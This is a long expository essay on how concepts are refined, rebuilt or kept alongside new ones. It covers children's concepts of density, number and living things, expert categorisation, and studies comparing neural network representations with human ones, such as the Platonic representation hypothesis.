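Scientists have kept an estimated 80% to 90% of the posits that appear in modern reference books. The count is 32 out of 40 if debated posits are treated as not surviving, and 32 out of 35 if they are left out. The rate for everything scientists have ever posited is probably lower. About two thirds of prominent single findings in medicine have held up, as have almost all broad claims that nearly all experts regard as fact, though the record for those claims is short.

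None of these measures how often concepts are refined, because a concept can change while keeping its name, or remain recoverable after losing it. Nobody appears to have estimated how often old concepts are recoverable. That would require drawing terms at random from old books, such as a chemistry textbook of 1780 and a medical one of 1850, and working out for each term whether a modern scientist could calculate what it described.

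Even a good count would apply only to observers like us. Human scientists learn their predecessors' concepts at school, publish in a shared language and have to persuade colleagues who were trained in the old theory. These practices favour new theories that keep old concepts, so part of the survival rate may come from how people pass on knowledge rather than from how the world is structured. An observer that learned directly from measurements would not have these reasons to keep old concepts. If Stanford is right that human imagination limits which theories scientists consider, an observer without that limit might also reach the unconceived alternatives much sooner, so a survival rate per century of human science would not predict how many of our concepts it kept.

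## Experiments with children: concepts that are enriched and concepts that are rebuilt

Young children hold many ideas about the world that nobody taught them. Many children are sure, for example, that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. This lets psychologists watch what happens to such ideas as a child learns more. They can also ask one child dozens of questions, which historians cannot do with Priestley.

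Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, distinguishes two ways children learn. In enrichment, a child uses existing concepts to learn new facts, such as that dogs have spleens. In conceptual change, the concepts themselves change. One may split into two, as when Joseph Black separated heat from temperature, or several may merge into one. A concept may also acquire a new core, as in the example of babies that Carey (2000) gives in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*. Young children think of a baby as essentially small and helpless. Once they understand reproduction, they see smallness and helplessness as consequences of being an animal's young.

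Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, uses Kuhn's term "incommensurable" for some of these old and new concepts, though only locally, because much else stays the same. If conceptual change is occurring, she argues, the new concepts should be hard to learn, children should at first interpret lessons about them in the old terms, and each child should answer consistently across very different tasks. Enrichment is always refinement, but conceptual change may be refinement or replacement.

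### Weight and density

The psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder found that some children think popcorn gets heavier when it pops, because it gets bigger. These children might have a single concept that fuses size and weight, or they might have two separate concepts and assume that bigger things always weigh more.

In *On differentiation*, Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) tested 78 children aged 3 to 9 with simpler tasks. Children predicted which cubes would fit into a box and which would make a foam rubber bridge collapse. Some cubes were large but light, and others were small but heavy. The children made only 11 errors in 624 answers about the box. They made more errors about the bridge, but slightly fewer on cubes whose size and weight conflicted (10%) than on the rest (14%). Even 3-year-olds therefore distinguish size from weight.

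Density was much harder. The researchers taught the children that steel objects are heavier for their size than aluminium ones, then covered ten blocks in yellow paper and asked each child to sort them into a steel family and an aluminium family. The largest aluminium block weighed 300 grams and the smallest steel block 72 grams, because the aluminium one had about 12 times the volume. A child who goes by weight alone puts both in the wrong family. Weight and density conflicted for only four of the ten blocks, but the children made 85% of their errors on those four.

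| Age | Sorted by density | Mixed density and weight | Sorted by weight | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 6% | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| 5 | 22% | 50% | 28% | 0% |
| 6–7 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 8–9 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

Smith and her colleagues concluded that the youngest children have no concept of density. Children of about 5 to 7 have one concept that covers both "heavy" and "heavy for its size", and they switch between the two without noticing. Children who gave mixed answers tended to sort a difficult block correctly if they had recently handled a block of similar size made of the other metal. On average, they had last handled such a block 1.8 blocks earlier when they were right and 3.1 blocks earlier when they were wrong.

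Mixed answers could also come from children who distinguish weight from density but struggle to allow for size. When the children held one block in each hand and said which was steel, only 4 of the 12 oldest were right both times. On a task where they could see the metals, 9 of these 12 answered every question by density. No one task can rule out trouble allowing for size, so the researchers infer a single concept from the whole set of tasks.

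An adult with scales and a ruler can work out the weight and density of every block. For six of the ten blocks, the two quantities indicate the same family. For the other four, a child's answer depends partly on which blocks came before, so no formula in weight and volume alone reproduces it. Field similarly described the word "heavier" as having no definite meaning where mass and weight conflict. Carey goes further, saying that the child's concept is incoherent from an adult's point of view, and that adults can understand it only by working through children's answers until they can reason as the children do. That makes the concept hard to translate, but the change is a refinement in the sense that adults have lost none of the information the child used.

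### Dividing matter and number

Smith, Solomon and Carey (2005) interviewed American children in grades three to six (about 8 to 12 years old) and asked what would happen if someone kept halving a piece of matter, and whether repeatedly halving a number would ever give zero. Children who accepted that numbers exist between 0 and 1 usually said that halving never reaches zero. They were also better at ordering fractions and decimals, and more likely to say that a tiny piece of matter still has weight. Carey takes this consistency as a sign that children move between two coherent systems, in which ideas about number and matter depend on each other.

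Older or better-taught children do better on most questions, which would produce some of this consistency even without a shared theory. But the two ideas could plausibly help each other, because a child who thinks only whole numbers exist has no number for the weight of a crumb lighter than a gram.

Smith built a course on this connection. Many pupils say that one grain of rice weighs 0 grams but agree that 50 grains weigh something. The teacher points out the contradiction, and the class weighs a fingerprint on a sensitive balance. Pupils then work with drawings of boxes containing dots, in which the number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight and the dots per box for density. At first, pupils understand the formula "density equals weight divided by volume" only as one thing equalling a second divided by a third. The drawings let them think about each quantity separately.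 TERC, an educational research organisation, later gave lessons to third graders, most of whom found it easier to accept that invisibly small pieces exist than that such pieces have weight.

Children who finish this transition keep their earlier concept of number. The next whole number after 3 is still 4, even though there is no next fraction. Their new idea of matter is not final. A number can be halved forever, but TERC notes that the division of matter eventually stops.

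### Living things

Young children also understand animals differently from adults. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, reports that most children of 4 or 5 have not yet learned that every kind of animal reproduces. In an experiment from her 1985 book, she told children that a person, a dog or a bee had an organ they had never heard of, and asked which other things had it. Four-year-olds generalized widely from people to other animals, but much less from dogs. Ten-year-olds and adults generalized from dogs as well. Carey concluded that young children understand animals by comparing them with people, and later rebuild the concept around functions such as growth and reproduction. Since plants also grow and reproduce, children can then class plants and animals together as living things. *Conceptual Change*, an encyclopedia article, adds that this merger is accompanied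 by a split, as children start to distinguish what is dead from what was never alive.

Norbert Ross, Douglas Medin and colleagues repeated the organ experiment in 2003 with urban white, rural white and rural Menominee (Native American) children in the United States. Only the city children used people as the starting point for reasoning about other animals. Even the youngest rural children generalized according to biological similarity. A human-centred concept of animals may therefore reflect how few animals city children meet, and children who see more of nature may have no such concept to give up.

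Merging plants and animals into one category of living things does not itself remove any distinctions, since a child who has learned that plants are alive can still tell a plant from an animal. If a younger child used "alive" to mean "moves by itself", an older one can still work out which things move by themselves.

### The shape of the Earth

In *Mental models of the earth*, a well-known study of children's mistaken theories, Vosniadou and Brewer (1992) questioned 60 American first, third and fifth graders about the Earth and asked them to draw it. They assigned 49 to one of six coherent models. Twenty-three children, including only 3 of the 20 first graders, thought of the Earth as a sphere with people all around it. Twelve pictured a hollow sphere with people on flat ground inside, and eight believed in two Earths, a flat one we live on and a round one in the sky. Four thought the Earth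 was a flattened sphere, and two thought it was a flat disc or rectangle. Vosniadou and Brewer argued that children start by assuming that the ground is flat and that things fall without support, and that when adults tell them the Earth is round, they build models that fit both their assumptions and what they have been told.

Critics suspected that the method had produced the models. Vosniadou and Brewer adjusted their criteria after looking at the answers, and they allowed each child one answer that contradicted the assigned model. In *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community* (2003), Nobes, Moore and colleagues fixed their criteria in advance and gave 167 children aged 4 to 8 in east London a choice of answers. Each child picked a sphere, a flat-topped sphere or a disc to represent the world, then said whether people could fall off the edge, whether they could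 live all over it, and whether the sky was all around it or only on top.

If children have coherent models, their answers should fit together. For example, a child who picks the disc should also say that people can fall off. If their knowledge consists of separate fragments, the share of children who give a particular combination of answers should be the product of the shares who give each answer. Among the 8-year-olds, 98% chose the sphere, 70% said that nobody could fall off, 90% said that people could live all over and 66% put the sky all around, so about 41% should get everything right even if the answers are unconnected. Overall, 36% of the children gave a combination that matched one of Vosniadou and Brewer's models, compared with 31% expected from unconnected answers and 82% in the original study. Most of that 36% had answered every question correctly, and only one child gave the full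 set of flat-Earth answers.

The wording of the original questions was also a problem. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, gave the original test to 44 astronomers and advanced astronomy students in France. Under the test's scoring rules, fewer than half had a coherent scientific model of the Earth. Many found the questions confusing. "Earth", for instance, can mean the planet or the ground. When 6- and 7-year-olds took a reworded version, they gave more scientific answers than the astronomers had given to the original.

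Asking children to choose among answers also has a weakness, because a child can recognise a globe without understanding why people in Australia do not fall off. Elise Baldy criticizes both sides on these grounds. Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee (2006), in *Children's representations of the earth*, compared the methods directly. Children seemed to have mistaken models when the researchers used questions like the original ones, and fragments of knowledge when they used other methods. The evidence that most young children hold a coherent false theory of the Earth is therefore weak. Many of them clearly lack the adult theory, though, since only 31% of the 4- and 5-year-olds in east London put the sky all around the world.

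Even a child who did believe in a flat Earth could keep the concept of flat ground after learning that the Earth is round. Over one kilometre, the Earth's surface drops only about 8 centimetres below a level line. The flat Earth is therefore a limiting case of the round one, and builders rely on this approximation every day.

Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, thinks that intuitive physics generally consists of many separate ideas. Someone explaining why summers are hot may reason that things are hotter when closer to a fire, and conclude that the Earth is nearer to the Sun in summer. The same person may never use that idea to explain anything else about the Sun. In diSessa's (2002) account, learners gradually adjust many such ideas, add new ones and organize them all into an expert's concept. If so, conceptual change in physics is more like learning when each idea applies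 than exchanging one theory for another, and most of the old ideas would remain in use.

### What infants already represent

Some concepts do not seem to change. Elizabeth Spelke and others have shown infants events that violate an expectation and measured whether they look longer. By two months, infants see an object partly hidden behind a barrier as a single whole, and expect solid objects not to pass through one another. Carey calls such systems core cognition, and takes the fact that their parts appear together as evidence that they are innate. Two-month-olds have seen thousands of things disappear behind other things but hardly any put into containers, yet their expectations about both emerge at the same age. Newly hatched chicks also represent objects, which shows that evolution can produce this ability without learning.

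Others suspect that infants learn these concepts through general abilities. Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, replies that nobody has shown how a baby could construct the concept of an object from simpler elements, such as sensations and movements. A convincing model of such learning would undermine this argument.

Spelke has argued that the principles infants use remain central to adults' understanding of objects, and that later learning mostly enriches them. Carey agrees that core cognition lasts for life, and under the right conditions adults do track objects with the same limits as infants. But she disagrees with Spelke about theories that people learn through language, such as those about matter and living things.

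The development of number concepts shows how enrichment and rebuilding fit together. Condry and Spelke (2008) describe two early number systems. One tracks up to three or four individual things exactly. In one experiment, infants of 10 to 12 months watched an experimenter put crackers into two buckets. They crawled to the bucket with three crackers rather than two, but chose at random between two and four. The other estimates larger numbers and can tell them apart only when the ratio between them is large enough. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. Neither system can represent exactly seven, or the rule that each whole number is one more than the last.

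American children learn to recite the number words shortly after their second birthday, but take at least another year and a half to understand what counting is for. A child first learns that "one" means one and treats every other number word as meaning "some". Seven to nine months later the child learns "two", then "three" and "four". Le Corre and colleagues (2006), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, checked whether younger children understand counting but find the tests too demanding. With few exceptions, children who failed the hard tests also failed the easy ones.

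Carey's explanation is a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. O. Quine. The memorized list "one, two, three, four" at first means no more to the child than "a, b, c, d". The child links the first few words to sets of one, two, three and four things, then notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the set. By generalizing this to the whole list, the child gains a concept that neither early system could express. Margolis and Laurence (2011) agree that people can learn new basic concepts, but argue that they can also do so in other ways and that bootstrapping is not a single process. On either view, the early systems remain alongside the new concept of number. An adult who can count to a million still estimates the size of a crowd at a glance.

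### A network that learns broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how a simple neural network learns to distinguish items. The network has an input for each item, an output for each property and one layer of hidden units between them. Each unit adds up its inputs, with no further processing. Each training step presents an item and slightly adjusts the connections to bring the predicted properties closer to the true ones.

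A small version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own, such as flying for the canary. This table of items and properties breaks down into independent patterns, which mathematicians find by singular value decomposition. The strongest pattern is what all four items share, with a strength s of √7, or about 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.73. The contrasts between canary and salmon, and between oak and rose, each have a strength of 1. If the network starts with a small amount a₀ of each pattern, the amount it has learned by time t is

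a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where τ depends on how large each adjustment is. The amount stays close to zero for some time and then rises quickly to s. If a₀ is 0.001, the network has learned half of the shared pattern after 1.5 units of time, half of the contrast between animals and plants after 2.2, and half of the contrast between canary and salmon after 3.5. A network without the hidden layer, starting from zero, reaches the halfway point of every pattern at the same time. The order therefore comes from the strength of the patterns in the data together with the network's depth.

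The model reproduces several findings about children. Its sudden improvements resemble the stages psychologists describe, although it makes small adjustments throughout. It also makes mistakes that nothing in its data supports. The network first predicts flying at the average rate for all four items, 1/4. As it learns to separate animals from plants, its prediction that salmon fly rises towards the average for animals, 1/2. With the starting value above, it peaks at about 0.38 before falling to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones.

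It is less certain that children learn in the same order as the network. Some experiments suggest that infants separate animals from vehicles before they separate one kind of animal from another, but Paul Quinn and Peter Eimas found that infants of three to four months could already distinguish pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Children also usually learn the word "dog" before "animal", the reverse of the network's order.

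The network only refines its concepts, keeping the contrast between animals and plants as it learns to tell a canary from a salmon. The researchers also supply every property from the start, so the network never has to invent one, whereas Carey thinks children do invent the concept of exact number. The network also could not calculate density from weight and volume, because adding up inputs cannot divide one quantity by another. Networks with more complicated units can do this, but the exact formula no longer holds for them.

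The network also cannot reproduce the late merger of plants and animals. Children discover what plants share with animals years after they can tell them apart, but the network first learns that all four items grow, because this is the strongest pattern in its data. Children's evidence changes during those years, as lessons about seeds and reproduction add to their observations of what moves. The researchers would have to change the network's data during training in a similar way to make it merge two kinds it had kept apart.

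## Experiments with experts: old concepts that persist beside new ones

Adults who spend years on a subject come to classify things differently from beginners. Psychologists can show a birdwatcher and a dog breeder the same robin, or a physicist and a first-year student the same problem, and compare their answers. They can also ask an expert to answer quickly and see whether childhood ideas return, which helps to show what happens to a concept after someone has revised it.

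### Finer kinds of birds and dogs

Most people who see a picture of a robin call it a "bird" rather than an "animal" or a "robin". In 1976 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues named this middle level of generality the basic level, and found that people also classify objects fastest at that level. *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) tested 12 bird experts and 12 dog experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as the novices for the other group's animals.

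When the experts named pictures as quickly as they could, they used specific names, such as "robin" or "beagle", for only 21% of the animals outside their field. The bird experts used specific names for 74% of the birds, and the dog experts for 40% of the dogs. In another test, each expert read a name, then saw a picture and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The table gives the average response times for the pictures that matched.

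| Experts | Pictures | Specific name, such as "robin" | General name, such as "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird experts | Birds | 635 ms | 616 ms |
| Bird experts | Dogs | 731 ms | 638 ms |
| Dog experts | Dogs | 608 ms | 630 ms |
| Dog experts | Birds | 824 ms | 737 ms |

Outside their field, both groups took about 90 milliseconds longer to confirm the specific name. Within it, one group took only about 20 milliseconds longer, and the other was about 20 milliseconds faster.

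These experts refined their concepts. Every robin is a bird, so anyone who recognizes a robin can also classify it as a bird. Tanaka and Taylor concluded that expertise makes specific categories easier to access but does not move the basic level, because "bird" is still the broadest category whose members have a similar shape. In *The Expertise of Perception*, Tanaka and Philibert (2022) review later work on birds, dogs and cars and describe the same shift towards specific categories.

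An old general concept can survive but become slower to use. In *Familiarity effects on categorization levels of faces and objects* (2009), people were slower and less accurate at placing familiar things in general categories than unfamiliar things. Expertise also does not always make categories more distinct. Tanaka and Taylor cite a 1984 study in which the categories of expert clinical psychologists were less distinct from one another than those of undergraduates.

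### Physics problems sorted by principle

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted them into groups by how they would solve the problems, without working them out on paper. The doctoral students made 8.4 groups on average and the undergraduates 8.6, but they shared only 5 of 20 distinct categories.

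The undergraduates grouped problems that mentioned the same objects or terms. Seven of the eight paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired two problems that looked nothing alike, because conservation of energy solves both.

Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects varied separately from the principle. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. One undergraduate sorted entirely by appearance and put two force problems and two energy problems in the same group. A physics professor sorted 19 of the 20 by the intended principle. A fourth-year student was in between, recognizing the force problems but splitting them by the objects they described.

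Unlike the bird experts, these physicists changed their grouping. They separated problems that beginners put together and joined problems that beginners separated, so neither way of sorting refines the other. Someone who knows only that a problem requires the conservation of energy cannot tell whether it involves a spring or a ramp.

The physicists had not lost the beginners' categories, however. When Chi and colleagues gave one of them three minutes to talk about inclined planes, she began with Newton's laws, the conservation of energy and the conditions under which each applies. She then described the planes much as an undergraduate had. In a separate task, graduate students and undergraduates circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, and the undergraduates circled nearly all the words that the graduate students did. Experts apparently start from the same details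 as beginners and use them to infer more abstract features, such as "no external forces", that point to a principle.

Superficial details can still mislead experts. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people whether two problems had similar solutions. Experts relied mainly on the underlying principle, but did worse when superficial similarities were misleading. Novices relied mainly on appearance, but could use principles.

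Later researchers have struggled to replicate the clear contrast between experts and novices reported in 1981. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, say that attempts "frequently fail" because the result depends heavily on which problems people sort. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012) cites work in which researchers could tell experts from novices only if they had deliberately built both the principles and the superficial features into the problem set. Most of the original cards are unavailable, and *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (2016) could use only seven of the problems. It also questions whether eight volunteers can represent the range of ability in a large class. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016) reports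 that a quarter of the 1981 experts had a category for springs.

The 1981 study therefore probably exaggerates the contrast. Beginners and experts both seem able to sort either way, and training changes which way they rely on.

### Experts who do different work

Experts on the same subject can divide it up differently, which suggests that greater knowledge alone does not determine the categories people use. In 1997 Douglas Medin and colleagues asked several kinds of tree expert in the Chicago area to sort the names of local species. Botanists who classify trees and workers who maintain parks both sorted largely by biological kind, though they gave different weight to particular features of the trees. Landscapers sorted by use, into groups such as street trees and weeds.

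The experts all knew a great deal about trees, so the difference in how they grouped them came more from their goals than from their capability. The landscapers also kept a second way of grouping trees, and did not rely on their groups based on use when asked which trees would share a disease.

Goals also affect which members of a category seem most typical. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 species by how good an example of a tree each was. Novices gave high ratings to trees they had heard of, while experts favored trees that came close to an ideal of being tall and not weedy. Neither group rated the average tree as the best example.

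The dog experts may have used specific names less often for a similar reason. Tanaka and Taylor point out that birdwatchers practise identifying species at a glance, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom or breed one or two breeds. Only one of their dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the naming test.

### Childhood ideas in educated adults

The physicists who sorted by principle could still see the ramps and springs, so it is unsurprising that they could still use those categories. It would be more surprising if people kept ideas that they would call false. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 short statements as true or false, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. For half the statements, such as that the Moon goes round the Earth, a typical childhood theory and the scientific one give the same answer.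 For the other half, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun, the two theories conflict. Both halves used the same kinds of sentence and had about the same average length.

| Subject | Correct when the theories agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Germs | 90% | 69% | 0.26 s |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 0.10 s |
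| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 0.56 s |
| Waves | 81% | 59% | 0.37 s |

When the theories conflicted, the students were less accurate and slower in every subject, and the slowdown was statistically significant in eight of the ten. It was small for evolution, at about a quarter of its standard deviation across students, and large for fractions, at about one standard deviation. It remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel left out wrong answers. In 2012 they published a version with 150 students, which Scientific American described. Shtulman and Young report in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that other groups have replicated the effect.

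Shtulman and Valcarcel expected people to have more trouble in subjects where they give up their childhood theory later. Accuracy fits this prediction: it fell by 23 percentage points in the last five subjects in the table, which people usually rethink in their teens or later, and by 19 in the first five. The researchers report the same pattern for speed, but the averages in the table show the opposite. People took an extra 0.30 seconds in the last five subjects and 0.38 in the first five.

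Professional scientists show similar effects. Shtulman and Valcarcel describe a 2009 experiment in which biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate when classifying plants as living things than when classifying animals. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston studied the belief, common among young children, that natural things exist for a purpose. They asked 80 scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations of natural events and objects. Half had to answer quickly, and half had unlimited time. According to The Psychologist, the hurried scientists accepted 29% of the false explanations that appealed to a purpose, and the others accepted 15%.

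The hurried scientists remained highly accurate on other statements, so they were not just guessing. Kelemen and Rosset (2009) had found the same with students in *The Human Function Compunction*. Under time pressure, students more often accepted false purposes, such as that the Sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life, but not other false explanations, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes. Scientists accepted fewer false purposes than students did, but about as many as academics in the humanities. Higher education thus seems to weaken the tendency, but a career in physical science does not seem to weaken it further.

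### Whether the old idea is still there

Shtulman and Valcarcel argue that students still hold their childhood theories and have to suppress them. Students asked whether coral is alive would think of two answers and lose time rejecting the one from the old theory. But they might also be slow because the scientific answer is harder to retrieve, even if nothing competes with it. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, though nobody grows up with a theory that penguins are not birds. Plants may similarly be less typical examples of living things than animals, which would slow even a biology professor who had no childhood theory left.

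It is also hard to tell why a student got a true-or-false question wrong. When the two theories conflict, the wrong answer is by design the childhood one, so a student who never learned the science and guesses will seem to fall back on intuition half the time. The students scored 47% on evolution and 50% on mechanics, about what guessing would produce.

Brain scans have not settled whether old concepts persist in experts. In 2014 Steve Masson and colleagues showed drawings of electric circuits to novices and people trained in physics. Many novices believe that one wire from a battery is enough to light a bulb. When a drawing showed this, the trained group had more activity than the novices in frontal brain areas that help hold back responses. In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics confronted with naive ideas in science* (2021), 25 physicists were slower and less accurate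 at judging naive ideas than at judging matched statements, and a network of frontal regions was more active when they judged the naive ideas.

These findings are consistent with suppression, but the same areas become active in many demanding tasks. Also, in the 2014 experiment, the impossible circuit looked correct to most novices, while the trained group noticed an error, and noticing an error could itself change brain activity.

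The best evidence for suppression is that people make specific mistakes that a slow search for the right answer would not produce. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* describes experiments in which undergraduates who had to answer quickly classed some moving but lifeless things as alive, as preschoolers do. Patients with Alzheimer's disease made the same mistake even with plenty of time, and defined life by movement. Trouble remembering the biological definition cannot by itself explain why they used movement instead.

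Even so, these people may not have kept a whole childhood theory. Movement is a good sign of life, and someone could use it as a rule of thumb without ever having had a theory of living things. A hurried reader may accept that the Sun shines to nurture life because they know that the Sun shines and that it nurtures life. The experiments are stronger evidence that old associations survive than that the systems of concepts Carey attributes to children do.

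### Coexistence as a third outcome

A biologist can still derive some childhood ideas from adult concepts, such as which things a young child would call alive. But nobody can derive a purpose for the Sun from astrophysics. A physicist who is still drawn to the idea that the Sun has a purpose has not refined that idea, because it does not follow from the newer explanation, and has not completely replaced it, because it still affects the physicist's answers.

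Shtulman and Lombrozo argue in *Bundles of Contradiction* that conceptual change usually adds to what people know instead of overwriting it, partly because the old concepts remain useful. The idea that closer means warmer misleads people about why summer is warm, but it also keeps them from burning themselves on a stove. In the theorems about successive refinement, keeping an old description takes a modest number of extra bits. If the suppression reading is right, keeping an old concept also makes people slower and more prone to mistakes, because they have to choose between two answers.

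The way brains learn may make old and new concepts more likely to coexist. Adults learn modern physics with brains already shaped by decades of everyday experience, such as seeing sunrises and feeling the heat of stoves, and those experiences continue. Scientific communities can drop a concept more completely because their members change. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston until his death, but chemists who trained later never had to unlearn it. Intuitions about motion and heat survive this turnover because each generation of children acquires them again.

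A neural network trained from scratch has no earlier ideas to suppress. When an existing network is trained on a new task, it often loses its ability to do the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The fact that human experts keep their old ideas is therefore weak evidence that an artificial system would. A network that learns from human writing might still acquire both the intuitive and the scientific idea, because people write about both.

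## Comparing machine and human representations as models improve

Neural networks have improved so quickly that researchers can compare dozens of them, from weak to very strong, to see whether their concepts come to resemble ours. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published a prediction on this question in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He attributed it to Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks. Olah had drawn a curve of how easily people can understand models as they get stronger. In his account, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models approach human level, their concepts become clearer. Beyond that level, Olah expected the concepts to stay clear but become "quite alien".

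Hubinger warned that this was his own interpretation, but Olah, in comments on the post, called it a pretty accurate description of his views. A reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any person, would fall on the curve. Olah guessed that it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped people could understand them with effort. Olah seems to have used "alien" to mean concepts that take more and more work to learn, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody could learn them.

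The evidence in 2019 was limited. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. In a review of the post, AXRP host Daniel Filan objected that a classifier's concepts can look human while nobody knows how the network constructs them.

Olah's curve describes how the clarity of a model's concepts and their similarity to human concepts change with capability. Most later studies measure only the similarity, by comparing how networks and people arrange the same items. If Olah is right, this similarity should rise with capability and then fall. The curve doesn't cover whether networks come to resemble one another, which they could do while becoming less like humans.

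### How researchers compare representations

A network processes a picture or sentence in successive stages, called layers. Its representation of that input is the list of numbers that one layer computes. The fifth number in one network's list has no particular counterpart in another's, so researchers usually compare how each network arranges a set of items.

One method compares similarity judgements by showing a person three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. The network's choice is the picture that remains once the two with the most similar representations are paired. The score is how often the network's choice matches the person's. Random guessing would match a third of the time, and because people disagree with one another, the best possible score on one widely used set of pictures is about 67%. A low score can mislead, because a network may represent a distinction, such as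 whether something is alive, that has little effect on how similar its representations are.

Neighbourhood overlap measures how often two networks place the same items closest together. For every item, researchers find the ten most similar items in each network and count how many appear on both lists. With 1,024 items, chance gives an overlap of about 1%. The measure ignores exact distances, and its interpretation depends on the number of items. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture may share only a broad theme with it, while among millions they may be almost identical to it.

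Researchers compare a network with a brain using linear prediction. They record how neurons respond to a set of images, fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to each neuron's response, and test the fit on other images. A good result shows that a simple calculation can recover the neurons' responses from the network, but not that the network relies on the same variables, since it may also compute thousands of things that the brain does not. Larger networks also have more activations to fit, which can inflate the score.

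### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. They compared 78 image networks by their neighbourhoods, the sets of images each network represents as most alike, and found that networks that did well on more visual tasks had more similar neighbourhoods. They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods overlapped with those of the image networks.

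Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if one exists, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also proved that in an idealized world where every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, corresponds to exactly one event, networks that learn which observations occur close together in time end up with the same measure of similarity. Up to a constant, this measure is the logarithm of how many times more often two events occur together than they would by chance.

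Real pictures and captions do not meet this condition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledged. A caption cannot convey everything a person sees in a solar eclipse, and a photograph cannot express a belief in free speech. The overlap they measured was also small, at most 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

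### Correcting for the size of networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks being compared, even when the networks are unrelated. One common measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities between items in one network with those in another and gives a score from 0 to 1. If two networks each produce d random numbers for each of n items, the expected score without correction is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, two networks that produce 256 random numbers each score about 0.2, and two that produce 4,096 each score about 0.8. Depth also inflates the reported similarity, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks offer more chances for a high score by luck.

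Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeating the whole analysis many times, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of image and language networks, the correlation between a language model's capability and its centred kernel alignment score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbourhood overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart the items are.

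Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the neighbourhood result too. They kept the same 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between an image network's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of image networks, and pairs of language models, kept an overlap of at least 0.35. With few items to choose from, both kinds of network may match a car with another car, but with millions, the image network can find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same model of car.

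When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of network therefore share broad groupings but order the members of each group differently. Longer captions helped only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested the original trend on newer language models. Models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge were no longer more similar to the image network, although the trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text.

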